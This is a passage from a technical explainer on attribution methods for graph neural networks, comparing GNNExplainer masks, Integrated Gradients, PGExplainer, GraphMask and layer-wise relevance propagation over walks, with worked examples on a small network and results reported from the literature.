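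Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a parameter whose gradient keeps its sign moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. Over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it moves by about 1, which takes a gate from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. Under the default settings, gates therefore tend to stop well short of 0 and 1, and an edge with a large effect may not score higher than an edge with a small one.

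The penalty coefficients are adjustable, and DIG, another library, sets both to 0.001. Because the size penalty is a sum, its weight also depends on the number of edges in the graph. At a coefficient of 0.005, a thousand open gates add 5 to the loss, while a two-class network that gives both classes equal probability has a prediction loss of only 0.69. PyTorch Geometric's documentation suggests adjusting the coefficient to the average number of neighbours.

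### The original tests

Ying and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic graphs with planted patterns. For BA-Shapes, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and added some random edges. They trained a GNN to predict whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all houses. A good explanation ranked the edges of the house above the others. They built similar tests from two joined BA-Shapes graphs, a binary tree with six-node cycles attached, and a binary tree with 3-by-3 grids attached (Tree-Grid).

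GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest test. On molecules it highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to cause mutations.

These results made GNNExplainer a standard point of comparison, but they came from comparing it with only two weak baselines, the gradient of the loss and the attention coefficients of a separately trained network. Integrated Gradients and occlusion were not included. The tests also rely on the network using the whole planted pattern, such as a house, although part of it may be enough to classify a node.

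### What a mask value means

In the small network, we can calculate the best masks exactly instead of running 100 rounds of Adam. The table compares these masks with the Integrated Gradients scores.

| Arc | Integrated Gradients | Mask without penalties | Mask with size coefficient 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c→a | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| d→a | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| e→b | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| a→v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b→v | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
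| Output with these gates | | 4 | 3 |

Without penalties, the loss falls whenever the output rises, so the best mask opens every arc that raises the output and closes the one that lowers it, regardless of the size of each contribution. The arcs c→a and e→b get the same score, although Integrated Gradients gives c→a three times as much as e→b. If all the node features were ten times larger, the original output would be 30 and the mask would be the same. A mask value is therefore not a share of the output, and the sum of the mask has no particular meaning. The mask also does not exactly preserve the prediction, because removing the evidence against "yes" raises the output from 3 to 4.

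The size penalty changes which arcs the mask keeps. Closing e→b and b→v lowers the output from 4 to 3, but this raises the loss by only 0.03 because the network already gives the predicted class a high probability. Once the penalty coefficient exceeds about 0.015, closing these two arcs reduces the penalty by more than it raises the loss. They then get the same score as d→a, although they support the prediction and d→a opposes it.

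Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this kind of error hindsight bias, because the optimizer starts from the answer and can find a smaller set of edges that would also have produced it. Their star-shaped graphs, where the network compares two edge colours, show this clearly. The network has to count every edge of both colours, but a single edge of the winning colour is enough to produce a "yes", and a "no" requires no edges. GNNExplainer kept only 16.8% of the edges that the network needed, although everything it kept was relevant. A direct search for the smallest sufficient set kept 16.7%. The near-identical figures suggest that the error comes from the objective and not from the gradient descent.

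The bias also appeared in the question-answering network. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer, which the network depends on most, 4.3% of its total score, even less than Integrated Gradients did.

### Masks follow the sign of the gradient

Ying and colleagues had rejected plain gradients for graphs, partly because a gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix can be very large over a very small interval. Yet gradient descent trains the mask, and He, Rafiey and colleagues showed that under some conditions the mask amounts to little more than the gradients' signs. They proved two propositions for a network that assigns nodes to one of two classes:

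- In a network with one linear layer, the subgraph with the highest mutual information contains exactly the neighbours, and their edges, whose contribution to the predicted class is positive.
- In a network of any depth, take one edge and hold the other gates fixed. If the output's gradient with respect to that edge's gate is positive at every value from 0 to 1, the best value is 1. If the gradient is negative throughout, the best value is 0.

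Both proofs use the fact that the probability of the predicted class increases with the output. In the one-layer case, the output is a sum of separate contributions, so keeping only the positive ones maximizes it. The second proof uses the fact that an increasing function on an interval is largest at the upper end. The second proposition doesn't cover the case where all the gates change together, and neither proposition accounts for the penalties.

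To test the idea, He, Rafiey and colleagues defined a deliberately crude method called Positive Gradients. It scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise, and it needs one backward pass instead of a training run. They compared the two methods' scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional.

The Negative Evidence test uses graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red nodes, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998, as expected from the first proposition. The size coefficient was only 0.001, which helps to explain why the mask kept all the supporting edges in this test but almost none in the star-shaped graphs.

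On Infection, where a four-layer ReLU network predicts the number of steps from each node to the nearest infected one, the similarity was 0.847. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because cosine similarity tends to be high between masks without negative values. If 60% of the edges have positive gradients, for example, a mask that gives every edge the same score reaches 0.77. Training was also short, at 100 rounds with a learning rate of 0.003, which by the reasoning above moves a typical gate only from 0.5 to about 0.57 or 0.43.

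He, Rafiey and colleagues also checked how often the condition in the second proposition holds. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to five layers on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets. For each edge, they lowered the gate from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the gradient changed sign. It did for almost all edges in graph classification but only a small percentage in node classification, with slightly more in the more nonlinear networks.

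The proposition therefore covers most edges in node classification but very few in graph classification. Masks for whole graphs still resembled Positive Gradients, and He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest that the penalties are responsible. The penalties push gates towards 0 or 1, so they may keep the edges whose gradients are positive at full weight, regardless of the gradients at intermediate weights. If the resemblance is general, it would also explain why plain edge gradients, which retain the size of each effect, have outperformed GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

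### Negative and irrelevant edges

A common objection to masks is that they don't distinguish evidence against a prediction from no evidence. Suppose the network in the Negative Evidence test predicts "more red". An edge to a blue neighbour has a negative gradient, so its gate closes. An edge to a grey neighbour has a gradient near zero, which alone would leave its gate near its random starting value. The size penalty closes that gate too, so both edges get a score of 0.

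He, Rafiey and colleagues propose running GNNExplainer a second time with the target class reversed. The second mask keeps the edges to blue neighbours, and subtracting it from the first gives positive, negative and near-zero scores. In their test, these scores had an average similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients.

This remedy suits a linear network with two classes, but with three colours there is no single opposite class to switch to. In the three-colour test, edges to the other colours also stopped having negative gradients, because the network could collect evidence for each class separately.

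Reversing the target can fail even with two classes if the network uses ReLUs. In the small network, the reversed target is the lowest possible output, and the ReLUs keep the output from falling below zero. Closing every gate brings the output to zero with no size penalty, so the best reversed mask is zero everywhere and d→a still looks irrelevant. Only a run that stops early would show the difference, because the gate of d→a rises at first while the others fall. Integrated Gradients and occlusion give d→a a negative score directly.

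### Restarts and small changes to the graph

GNNExplainer starts from random gates, and its scores can depend heavily on them, whereas Integrated Gradients always gives the same scores for the same network, graph and number of steps. Di Mauro and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on networks that classify whole graphs, running it five times per graph with the default 100 rounds. The rankings from different runs often correlated only weakly. In a separate pilot, they tried up to 1,600 rounds and found no point at which the ranking settled.

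The random starting values probably affect the final ranking because Adam moves the parameters in steps of about equal size. If two arcs both support the prediction, their parameters rise by about the same amount, so the arc with the higher start tends to finish with the higher score. In a graph of 20 nodes, the starting parameters have a standard deviation of 0.32, which is substantial compared with a total movement of about 1. More rounds do not necessarily help, because the gates of all supporting arcs approach 1 and the ranking then depends on tiny differences between them.

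The random starting values of the gates can also determine whether an arc gets a nonzero score, so two runs on the same graph can score it entirely differently. In the variant of the small network where d's features are (0, 4), the sum at node a is 1.5 − 2 when all gates are 0.5. Its ReLU therefore returns zero, and c→a, d→a and a→v all have a gradient of zero. PyTorch Geometric then fixes their scores at 0. In roughly one start in four, however, the random gates let more through from c than from d. The ReLU then returns a positive value, and the run can score c→a and a→v as supporting the prediction.

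The entropy penalty can also amplify a bad start. He, Rafiey and colleagues show that, on average, it has no effect at first and then speeds up whatever movement the first step began. The initial effect is zero on average because the average gate starts at 0.5, but individual gates start higher or lower. In the original small network, suppose the gate of d→a starts at 0.73 and the others at 0.5. The prediction loss pulls this gate down with a slope of 0.17, but the entropy penalty pushes it up with a slope of 0.20, so the gate opens further even though the arc opposes the prediction. The gate starts at 0.73 or higher in about 4% of runs.

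Slightly changing the graph can also change the explanation. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, rewired a few of a node's edges or slightly altered its features, and compared the top quarter of edges before and after. On a graph for predicting credit defaults, GNNExplainer had an instability of 0.375, against 0.376 for edges chosen at random. Two independent random choices of a quarter of the edges would differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, so the two explanations overlapped no more than they would by chance. Restarts alone could account for much of this, since GNNExplainer can give different answers when it is run again on the same graph.

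Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* that deliberately changing only two edges can replace up to 70% of the edges in an explanation while the network's prediction stays correct. Two random changes replaced 35% of GNNExplainer's edges on a set of molecules.

### Training one predictor for many inputs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every prediction. PGExplainer and GraphMask instead train a small neural network once, on many predictions, to compute each edge's mask value from information about that edge. Once trained, this small network can score the edges of new graphs without further optimization.

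PGExplainer comes from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Its predictor takes the final vectors of the arc's two nodes and, for node classification, the vector of the node whose prediction it explains. It returns a number s, from which training samples a random gate:

$$g=\sigma\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+s}{\tau}\right)$$

ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, the gate becomes either open, with probability σ(s), or closed. At higher temperatures it varies smoothly with s, so gradient descent can train the predictor. The loss compares the class probabilities from the gated graph with the original ones, instead of rewarding the highest possible confidence. In the small network, this loss is at its minimum with every gate open, so closing d→a cannot lower it. The loss is equally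 low with only c→a and a→v open, because the output is again 3. For explaining graph classification, Luo and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve up to 24.7% higher than that of the leading earlier method. This area measures how well the scores rank relevant edges above the rest.

GraphMask, from Schlichtkrull and colleagues, predicts a separate gate for each edge in each layer. Its predictor uses only the message and the two nodes' vectors at that layer, so it cannot base a gate on the final answer. The gates can close completely, and training minimizes the number left open while keeping the output within a set tolerance of the original. On the star-shaped graphs, GraphMask kept 100% of the edges that the network needed, whereas optimizing the gates separately for each input kept only 26.2%. Sharing the predictor therefore prevents hindsight bias in this test. In the question-answering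 network, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, more than half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Five runs with different random seeds kept fairly similar sets of edges.

A shared predictor can still produce unstable scores. In the credit-default test, Agarwal and colleagues measured an instability of 0.036 for GraphMask but 0.364 for PGExplainer, which is close to random. Stable scores can also be poor. On a large citation network, GraphMask was the most stable of the nine methods they compared, but keeping only the edges it selected changed the GNN's predictions more than keeping random edges did.

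## Relevance propagation along walks

Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer weaken edges and track how the output changes, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) leaves the graph as it is. LRP divides the output value among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and continues down to the input features. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where it scores pixels. In a GNN it can score whole walks, such as c→a→v in the small network.

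### Dividing the value of one neuron

A neuron k sums contributions from its inputs. Input j contributes $a_jw_{jk}$, its value times a weight. If the neuron has received relevance $R_k$ from the layer above, the simplest rule, LRP-0, passes this share to input j:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{i}a_{i}w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

The shares add up to $R_k$. If this conservation holds at every neuron, the scores at the input add up to the output.

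In the small network, node a has the value 3 − 1 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, c gets 3/2 of it, which is 3, and d gets −1/2 of it, which is −1. Gradient times input gives the same numbers. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP is ordinary backpropagation with the derivative replaced by the ratio of a neuron's output to its summed input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the input is positive and both 0 when it is negative, which is why the two methods match here.

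If the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the division is numerically unstable. The ε rule therefore adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001. Adding ε reduces the total relevance passed on. With an exaggerated ε of 1, c would get 2 and d −0.67, so a third of node a's relevance would disappear.

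The γ rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight with

$$w_{jk}^{\wedge}=w_{jk}+\gamma\max(0,w_{jk})$$

With γ = 1, positive weights double and negative ones stay the same. The contributions to node a become 6 and −1, which sum to 5. Node c therefore gets 6/5 of 2, or 2.4, and d gets −0.4, so the total is still 2 and relevance is conserved.

### What γ buys and what it distorts

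A positive γ helps when large contributions cancel. If d's features are changed to (0, 2.9), node a has the value 0.1. LRP-0 then gives c a score of 3 and d a score of −2.9, even though a passes on almost nothing. With γ = 1, the scores are 0.19 and −0.09. Such cancellations accumulate over many layers, and in deep networks the gradient can change erratically between similar inputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues call this gradient shattering in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* and argue that it makes gradient-based explanations systematically noisy.

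Removing the arc d→a in this example would raise the output by 2.9, but its score is only −0.09. As γ grows, the scores for evidence against a prediction shrink toward zero. With d's original features, the score goes from −1 under LRP-0 to −0.4 at γ = 1 and −0.18 at γ = 3.

The γ rule can also credit an input that has no effect, a failure that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes for some LRP rules. Suppose an input with the value 1 feeds two neurons that both copy it. The output adds one copy, subtracts the other, and adds a second input that is also 1. The first input cancels out, and LRP-0 correctly gives it 0. With γ = 1 the three contributions become 2, −1 and 2, so the first input gets a third of the output.

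The γ rule can produce shares with the wrong sign when a neuron's output is negative. If a neuron without a ReLU receives 3 and −4, its value is −1. With γ = 1, the rule turns the contributions into 6 and −4, whose sum is positive. The input that raised the value then gets a share of −3, and the one that lowered it gets 2. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalized rule that amplifies the negative contributions when the neuron's value is negative. Setting γ to zero in the last layer also avoids the problem there.

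### From a Taylor expansion to walks

In the small network, LRP-0 applied to the node features gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients over features, so the arcs a→v and b→v again get no score. Schnake and colleagues instead treat the graph as the true input. Because the graph enters at every layer, its edges act jointly, and a first-order method can't represent this joint effect.

They therefore use a higher-order Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a reference point by its first, second and higher derivatives. Let $\lambda_e$ be the number that multiplies the message on arc e. It is the arc's weight in the small network and the normalized coefficient in a GCN. The argument assumes a network of L layers, built from ReLUs and linear maps without biases:

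1. As with the gates in Integrated Gradients, multiplying every λ by a positive number s switches no ReLU on or off, so along this line the output is a polynomial in which every term has degree L.
2. Take the graph with all its weights multiplied by s as the reference point, and let s shrink towards zero.
3. The terms of order below L vanish, because their derivatives still contain factors of λ that go to zero. The terms of order above L are zero, because a polynomial of degree L has no higher derivatives.

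Only the terms of order L remain, one for each bag B of L arcs $e_1,\dots,e_L$, in which an arc may occur more than once:

$$f=\sum_B R_B,\qquad R_B=\frac{1}{\alpha_B!}\,\frac{\partial^L f}{\partial\lambda_{e_1}\cdots\partial\lambda_{e_L}}\,\lambda_{e_1}\cdots\lambda_{e_L}$$

Here $\alpha_B!$ is the product of the factorials of the number of times each arc occurs in the bag $B$. Dividing by it corrects for repeated arcs. For example, the second derivative of $\lambda^2$ is 2, and dividing by 2! gives a contribution of 1. In the small network, the output near its actual weights is $3\lambda_{ca}\lambda_{av}-\lambda_{da}\lambda_{av}+\lambda_{eb}\lambda_{bv}$, so the three bags have relevances of 3, −1 and 1.

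A bag does not record the order in which information crosses its arcs. For example, the bag with u→w and w→u covers both the walks u→w→u and w→u→w. Schnake and colleagues separate such walks by giving each layer its own copy of every λ. The output is linear in each layer's copies, so only products with one arc from each layer remain, and each corresponds to a walk. The relevances of a bag's walks add up to the bag's relevance.

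### Gradient times input, nested

Separate copies also avoid the need to compute derivatives of order L directly. The simpler of the two algorithms, GNN-GI, applies gradient times input once per layer. In the small network, it first gives a→v in the last layer a score of $\lambda_{av}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3\lambda_{ca}-\lambda_{da})$, which equals 2. This score depends on the first layer's weights, so the algorithm differentiates it with respect to $\lambda_{ca}$ and multiplies by $\lambda_{ca}$, which gives 3 for c→a→v. The same step with $\lambda_{da}$ gives −1 for d→a→v.

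GNN-LRP replaces each of these steps with an LRP step. For a GCN, the rule is

$$R_{jK\dots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w_{jk}^{\wedge}}{\sum_{I}\sum_{i\in I}\lambda_{IK}\,h_i\,w_{ik}^{\wedge}}\;R_{k\dots}$$

- J and K are the walk's nodes in two successive layers, and the dots stand for the rest of the walk up to the output.
- j and k are single neurons, meaning entries of the vectors of J and K.
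- $h_j$ is the value of neuron j, $w_{jk}$ is the layer's weight from j to k, and the symbol ∧ marks the γ adjustment.
- $\lambda_{JK}$ is the coefficient of the message from J to K.
- I runs over every node that sends K a message, including K itself, and i runs over the neurons of I.
- $R_{k\dots}$ is the relevance that neuron k has received along the rest of the walk.

After the first layer, adding up the relevance of the starting node's neurons gives the relevance of the walk. The sum for j covers only the neurons of K, which keeps each walk's relevance separate. Ordinary LRP would collect relevance for j from every node that J sends messages to.

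The γ adjustment applies to each neuron's contribution, not to a node's whole message. Schnake and colleagues justify repeating the rule at each layer by treating a neuron's relevance as its value times a roughly constant factor. If γ acted on whole messages, relevance would no longer have this form, and they could not continue to the layer below.

In the small network, the second layer divides the output, 3, into 2 for node a and 1 for node b. The first layer then divides node a's relevance as before.

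| Walk | LRP-0 (same as GNN-GI) | γ = 1 in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| c→a→v | 3 | 2.4 |
| d→a→v | −1 | −0.4 |
| e→b→v | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

These are scores for walks, and a further rule has to turn them into scores for edges.

A program can compute a walk's relevance with automatic differentiation. It computes each layer with the adjusted weights, then rescales the result to the layer's original output by a factor it treats as constant. It also blocks the gradient at every node not on the walk. The walk's relevance is then the gradient with respect to the starting node's features, times those features.

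### When the walks add up to the output

Without biases and with a negligible ε, the relevances of all walks add up to the output. Integrated Gradients scores instead add up to the output minus its value with all gates closed. GNN-LRP counts self-connections as part of the graph, so a walk can stay at one node for several layers, and a molecule's atoms can receive relevance separately from its bonds.

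A walk through a closed ReLU gets zero relevance, even under rules that conserve relevance. In the variant where d's features are (0, 4), node a has the value 0, so it has no relevance to divide. The walk d→a→v gets 0 under every rule above, just as the edge d→a did under plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

With biases, the walk scores may no longer add up to the output, because a bias contributes to the output without belonging to any walk. Suppose node a has a bias of −1, so that its value falls from 2 to 1. GNN-GI still gives 3 and −1 to the two walks through a, which add up to 2 instead of 1. One remedy is to treat the bias as an extra input. With γ = 1, the contributions are then 6 and −1 from the walks and −1 from the bias, and the walks get 1.5 and −0.25. Their sum of 1.25 is closer to 1, because γ shrinks the share of a negative bias along with other negative shares. The GCN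 rule as written leaves the bias out of the denominator. It gives the walks 1.2 and −0.2, which add up to exactly 1, but only because the rule spreads the effect of the bias over the walks.

Positive biases are worse because they can produce an output at a node that receives no input. Schnake and colleagues trained networks whose biases could not be positive for their synthetic tests, but someone explaining an existing network doesn't have that option. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) gives the general condition that relevance is conserved except for the amount that stabilizers and biases absorb.

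### The tests of 2020

Schnake and colleagues evaluated the walks by adding and removing nodes. In the activation task, they started from an empty graph, added nodes in the order predicted to raise the output fastest, and averaged the output over the sequence. In the pruning task, they removed nodes from the full graph in the order predicted to change the output least, and averaged the size of the change. They made these predictions from each explanation by summing the relevance of the walks within a set of nodes for GNN-LRP and GNN-GI, or of the edges within it for GNNExplainer.

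The first three networks classified synthetic graphs of 20 nodes by how the graphs had grown. One of them was a spectral network, which uses powers of the adjacency matrix. A GCN judged the sentiment of sentences from their parse trees, and SchNet, a GNN for chemistry, predicted the energy and dipole moment of molecules. The last network was VGG-16, an image classifier treated as a GNN on a grid of pixels.

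| Network | Activation: GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer | Pruning: GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, synthetic | 2.72 | 1.86 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| GIN, synthetic | 3.92 | 3.23 | 3.81 | 2.85 | 3.22 | 3.05 |
| Spectral, synthetic | 2.29 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 2.22 | 2.58 | 2.61 |
| GCN, sentiment | 20.05 | 19.95 | 20.23 | 20.12 | 20.72 | 20.37 |
| SchNet, energy (thousands) | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
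| SchNet, dipole moment | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16 | 14.04 | 12.03 | not run | 6.05 | 7.78 | not run |

Higher scores are better for activation, and lower scores are better for pruning. Schnake and colleagues concluded that GNN-LRP was systematically the best method, but GNNExplainer scored higher on the activation task for sentiment, with 20.23 to GNN-LRP's 20.05. Random ordering scored 15.27, so the methods were close together by comparison. GNN-LRP and GNN-GI have the same results on SchNet because its structure required γ = 0.

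The comparison with GNN-GI is good evidence for γ, since the two methods otherwise work the same way and the gap is wide on VGG-16, the deepest network. The comparison with GNNExplainer is less fair, because it predicts the effect of a group of nodes by adding up mask parameters, which are not shares of the output. The tests also did not include Integrated Gradients over edges.

Some of the best evidence that walks are useful comes from what they revealed about the networks. In the sentiment GCN, walks showed that the network counted the name "Hugh Grant" as positive and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. A simpler model that ignores word order scored "like" as positive even after "didn't", whereas the GCN's walks combined the words correctly. In SchNet, average bond relevance over 1,000 molecules rose from single to double to triple bonds, although the network receives only atom types and distances.

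### Why there are too many walks

Each additional layer multiplies the number of walks by the number of nodes that each node receives messages from. If every node receives messages from four neighbours and from itself, 125 three-layer walks or 78,125 seven-layer walks end at a given node. For a prediction about the whole graph, the total is the sum of these counts over all nodes. GNN-LRP needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk.

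Xiong, Schnake and colleagues presented two ways around this at the ICML conference in 2022 and 2023, although preprints of both papers appeared only in May 2026. Both methods use the fact that a walk's relevance is a product with one factor per layer, where each factor depends only on the two nodes it connects. The probability of a path through a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, has the same form. Standard algorithms for Markov chains therefore also work for walks, even though relevance factors can be negative.

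### Adding up the walks in a subgraph

The method of Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, computes the total relevance of all walks that stay inside a chosen set of nodes S. All the walks that pass through a node in a given layer share the same possible continuations above it, so the algorithm can add those up once instead of once per walk:

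$$r_J=\sum_{K\in S}T_{JK}\,r_K$$

Here $r_K$ lists the relevance of K's neurons, and the matrix $T_{JK}$ contains the fractions from the GNN-LRP rule. The sum-product algorithm applies this step from the top layer down, then adds up the relevance of the nodes in S at the input. It reduces the amount of computation from about $|S|^L$ to $L|S|^2$, where |S| is the number of nodes in S. If S contains the whole graph, the result is ordinary LRP.

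For five-node subgraphs, the time fell from 224 to 4.2 milliseconds with a three-layer GIN and from 142 seconds to 9.8 milliseconds with a seven-layer GIN.

The result is the subgraph's share of the original prediction, which can differ from the network's output for the subgraph alone. In the small network with γ = 1, the set {a, c, v} has a relevance of 2.4, but the network outputs 3 when run on that set alone.

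The definition also ignores any walk that leaves S even once. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a version that multiplies a walk's relevance by α, a number between 0 and 1, once for each position outside S. On synthetic graphs with random surroundings, an α near 0 worked best, as expected, since the surroundings carry no information. On molecules and sentences, a larger α sometimes ordered the nodes better. No general method yet exists for choosing α in advance.

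### Finding the strongest walks

The other method finds the walks with the highest relevance without listing every walk. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, replace the sums of the previous algorithm with maxima. At each node they keep only the best continuation towards the output. To find further walks, they group the remaining walks by the layer where each first departs from the best walk, take the best walk from each group, and repeat.

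Negative factors complicate the search because two of them multiply to a positive number. For walks through single neurons, the algorithm EMP-neu therefore finds the walks with the largest absolute values and then drops the negative ones. This search is exact, but a strong walk through neurons is not necessarily part of a strong walk through nodes. The relevance of a walk through nodes is the sum over many walks through neurons, so many weak ones can outweigh a strong one.

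For walks through nodes, Xiong and colleagues offer an approximation, AMP-ave, which compares continuations by their total relevance over all of a node's neurons. This can miss the highest-scoring walk. Suppose a node p has the vector (4, 3). Two neighbours each supply 2 to its first value, and a third supplies 3 to its second. Above p, ReLUs restrict one route to the output to the first value and another to the second. The first route carries 4 and the second 3, so AMP-ave keeps the first. The best walk it can then find scores 2, but the walk from the third neighbour along the second route scores 3.

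Such errors are rare if a node's neurons all divide their relevance across the layer below in similar proportions. A positive γ makes the proportions more alike, and AMP-ave was generally accurate on four datasets when γ was at least 0.2, but poor when γ was 0. The choice of γ affects both the scores and the chance of finding the highest-scoring walks.

Xiong and colleagues also simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people and trained a four-layer GCN to predict who would be infected. The five strongest walks included the true chain of infection in 94.22% of cases. Finding the single strongest walk took 0.14 seconds, while they estimated that scoring every walk would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years. Recovering the chain tests the explanation only indirectly, because the network could have made its prediction without using that chain.

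### A search that claims to be exact

He, Rafiey and colleagues observed that AMP-ave is the standard algorithm for finding the longest path in a graph without cycles, applied to the layered computation graph. They proposed a version they describe as exact. It multiplies the gradients along each partial walk, multiplies the result by the vector of the node the walk has reached, and keeps the best continuation. In their Infection test, this version recovered 99.07% of the true paths from the nearest infected node, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, and both took about eight seconds.

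The search does better on this test, but it is not exact in general. It also keeps only one continuation per node, so it fails at the node p above for the same reason. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient times a node's vector equals the total LRP-0 relevance that AMP-ave compares, so the two methods should keep the same continuations. Their results therefore probably differ because of biases or how the test implemented AMP-ave. The test also used gradients, which correspond to γ = 0, and Xiong and colleagues had found AMP-ave unreliable in that setting.

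## Projecting walk relevance onto edges

GNN-LRP scores walks, while Integrated Gradients (IG) and GNNExplainer score edges. Ranking edges by walk relevance, or comparing all three methods on one graph, therefore requires a projection onto edges, a rule that turns walk relevances into one number per edge. Researchers use several such rules, which can rank the same edges differently. Under certain conditions, one of them gives exactly the same scores as IG.

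### Three projection rules

A walk W visits the nodes $n_0, n_1, \dots, n_L$ and crosses the arc $n_{l-1}\to n_l$ in layer l. Its relevance is $R_W$. The layer score of an arc e is the total relevance of the walks that cross it in one chosen layer:

$$S_l(e)=\sum_{W\text{ crosses }e\text{ in layer }l}R_W$$

For the first layer, this projection groups walks by their first arc, and Xiong and colleagues (2023) call it edge-level GNN-LRP. Schnake and colleagues point out that grouping walks by their first node instead gives the node scores of ordinary LRP.

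The layer average uses every layer. If $k_W(e)$ is the number of times that W crosses e, then

$$\bar S(e)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}S_l(e)=\frac1L\sum_W k_W(e)\,R_W$$

Leaving out the division by L gives the sum over layers, which ranks the edges of a graph in the same order.

The best-walk score is the highest relevance of any walk that contains the arc:

$$S_{\max}(e)=\max_{W\ni e}R_W$$

For an undirected edge, one can add the scores of its two arcs under the first two rules and take the larger score under the best-walk rule.

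In the small network, the walks c→a→v, d→a→v and e→b→v have relevances of 3, −1 and 1 under LRP-0. The rules give these scores:

| Arc | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer average | Best walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c→a | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| d→a | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| e→b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a→v | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b→v | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The input-layer version assigns a→v no relevance, although removing that arc lowers the output by 2. No walk to v can begin with a→v, because it would reach v one layer too early and v has no self-connection to supply the remaining step. This problem is smaller in networks with self-connections. It is also smaller when the prediction is about a whole graph, because walks can then end at any node and every arc can be a first step.

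The layer average covers all five arcs, and its scores add up to the output. The best-walk scores have no meaningful total because the full relevance of 3 from the walk c→a→v counts toward both of its arcs.

He, Rafiey and colleagues show that the rule behind GOAt divides each walk's gradient-based relevance equally among its distinct factors. An arc that a walk crosses twice then gets the same share as one it crosses once, whereas the layer average gives the repeated arc twice as much.

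### One backward pass is enough

A layer score can be a sum over millions of walks, but nobody has to list them. Xiong and colleagues (2022) define the relevance of a partial walk as the total relevance of all the walks that pass through its nodes at the given layers. An arc in one layer is a partial walk with two nodes. Everything above the arc J→K is already summed up in $R_k$, the relevance that ordinary LRP gives each neuron k of K. The arc's score is the share of this relevance that the GNN-LRP rule sends to J:

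$$S_l(J\to K)=\sum_{j\in J}\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w_{jk}^{\wedge}}{\sum_I\sum_{i\in I}\lambda_{IK}\,h_i\,w_{ik}^{\wedge}}\,R_k$$

The rule only divides this amount further in the layers below, so the total stays the same. A forward pass computes the values $h$, and one backward pass computes $R_k$ for every neuron. The backward pass also computes the scores of all arcs in all layers, and averaging them needs no further pass.

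The formula is simpler for gradient-based relevance. An arc's score in one layer is its message times the gradient of the output with respect to the receiver's summed messages, as He, Rafiey and colleagues show. The message on a→v is 2 and the gradient at v is 1, so the score is 2. A program can compute all the derivatives at once by giving each layer its own copy of every gate.

The shortcut relies on the lower layers conserving relevance. If node a has a bias of −1, for example, the relevance that crosses a→v is 1, but the gradient-based relevances of the two walks through a add up to 2. With biases, the relevance that crosses the arc and the total relevance of the walks through it are therefore different scores, and a software description should specify which one the software computes.

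A similar shortcut can keep more of the walk than one arc. Schnake and colleagues compute the relevance of a single walk by stopping the gradient at every node in each layer except the one on the walk. If they let the gradient through all the nodes in one layer, they get the total relevance of the walks that differ only in that layer. For the image classifier VGG-16, they kept only the start and end of a walk within each block of layers. Each end point depends on a small patch of the image, so they could process many walks together and needed only about 49 backward passes per block.

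The best-walk score generally has no such shortcut, because a maximum over walks does not commute with the sum over each node's neurons. It requires a walk search such as AMP-ave, which is approximate.

### When the layer average equals Integrated Gradients

In the small network, the layer averages are exactly the IG scores. This holds for any network that meets three conditions:

- The network has no biases.
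- The coefficients of the messages are fixed, so they don't change when the gates do.
- Every connection has a gate, including each node's connection to itself.

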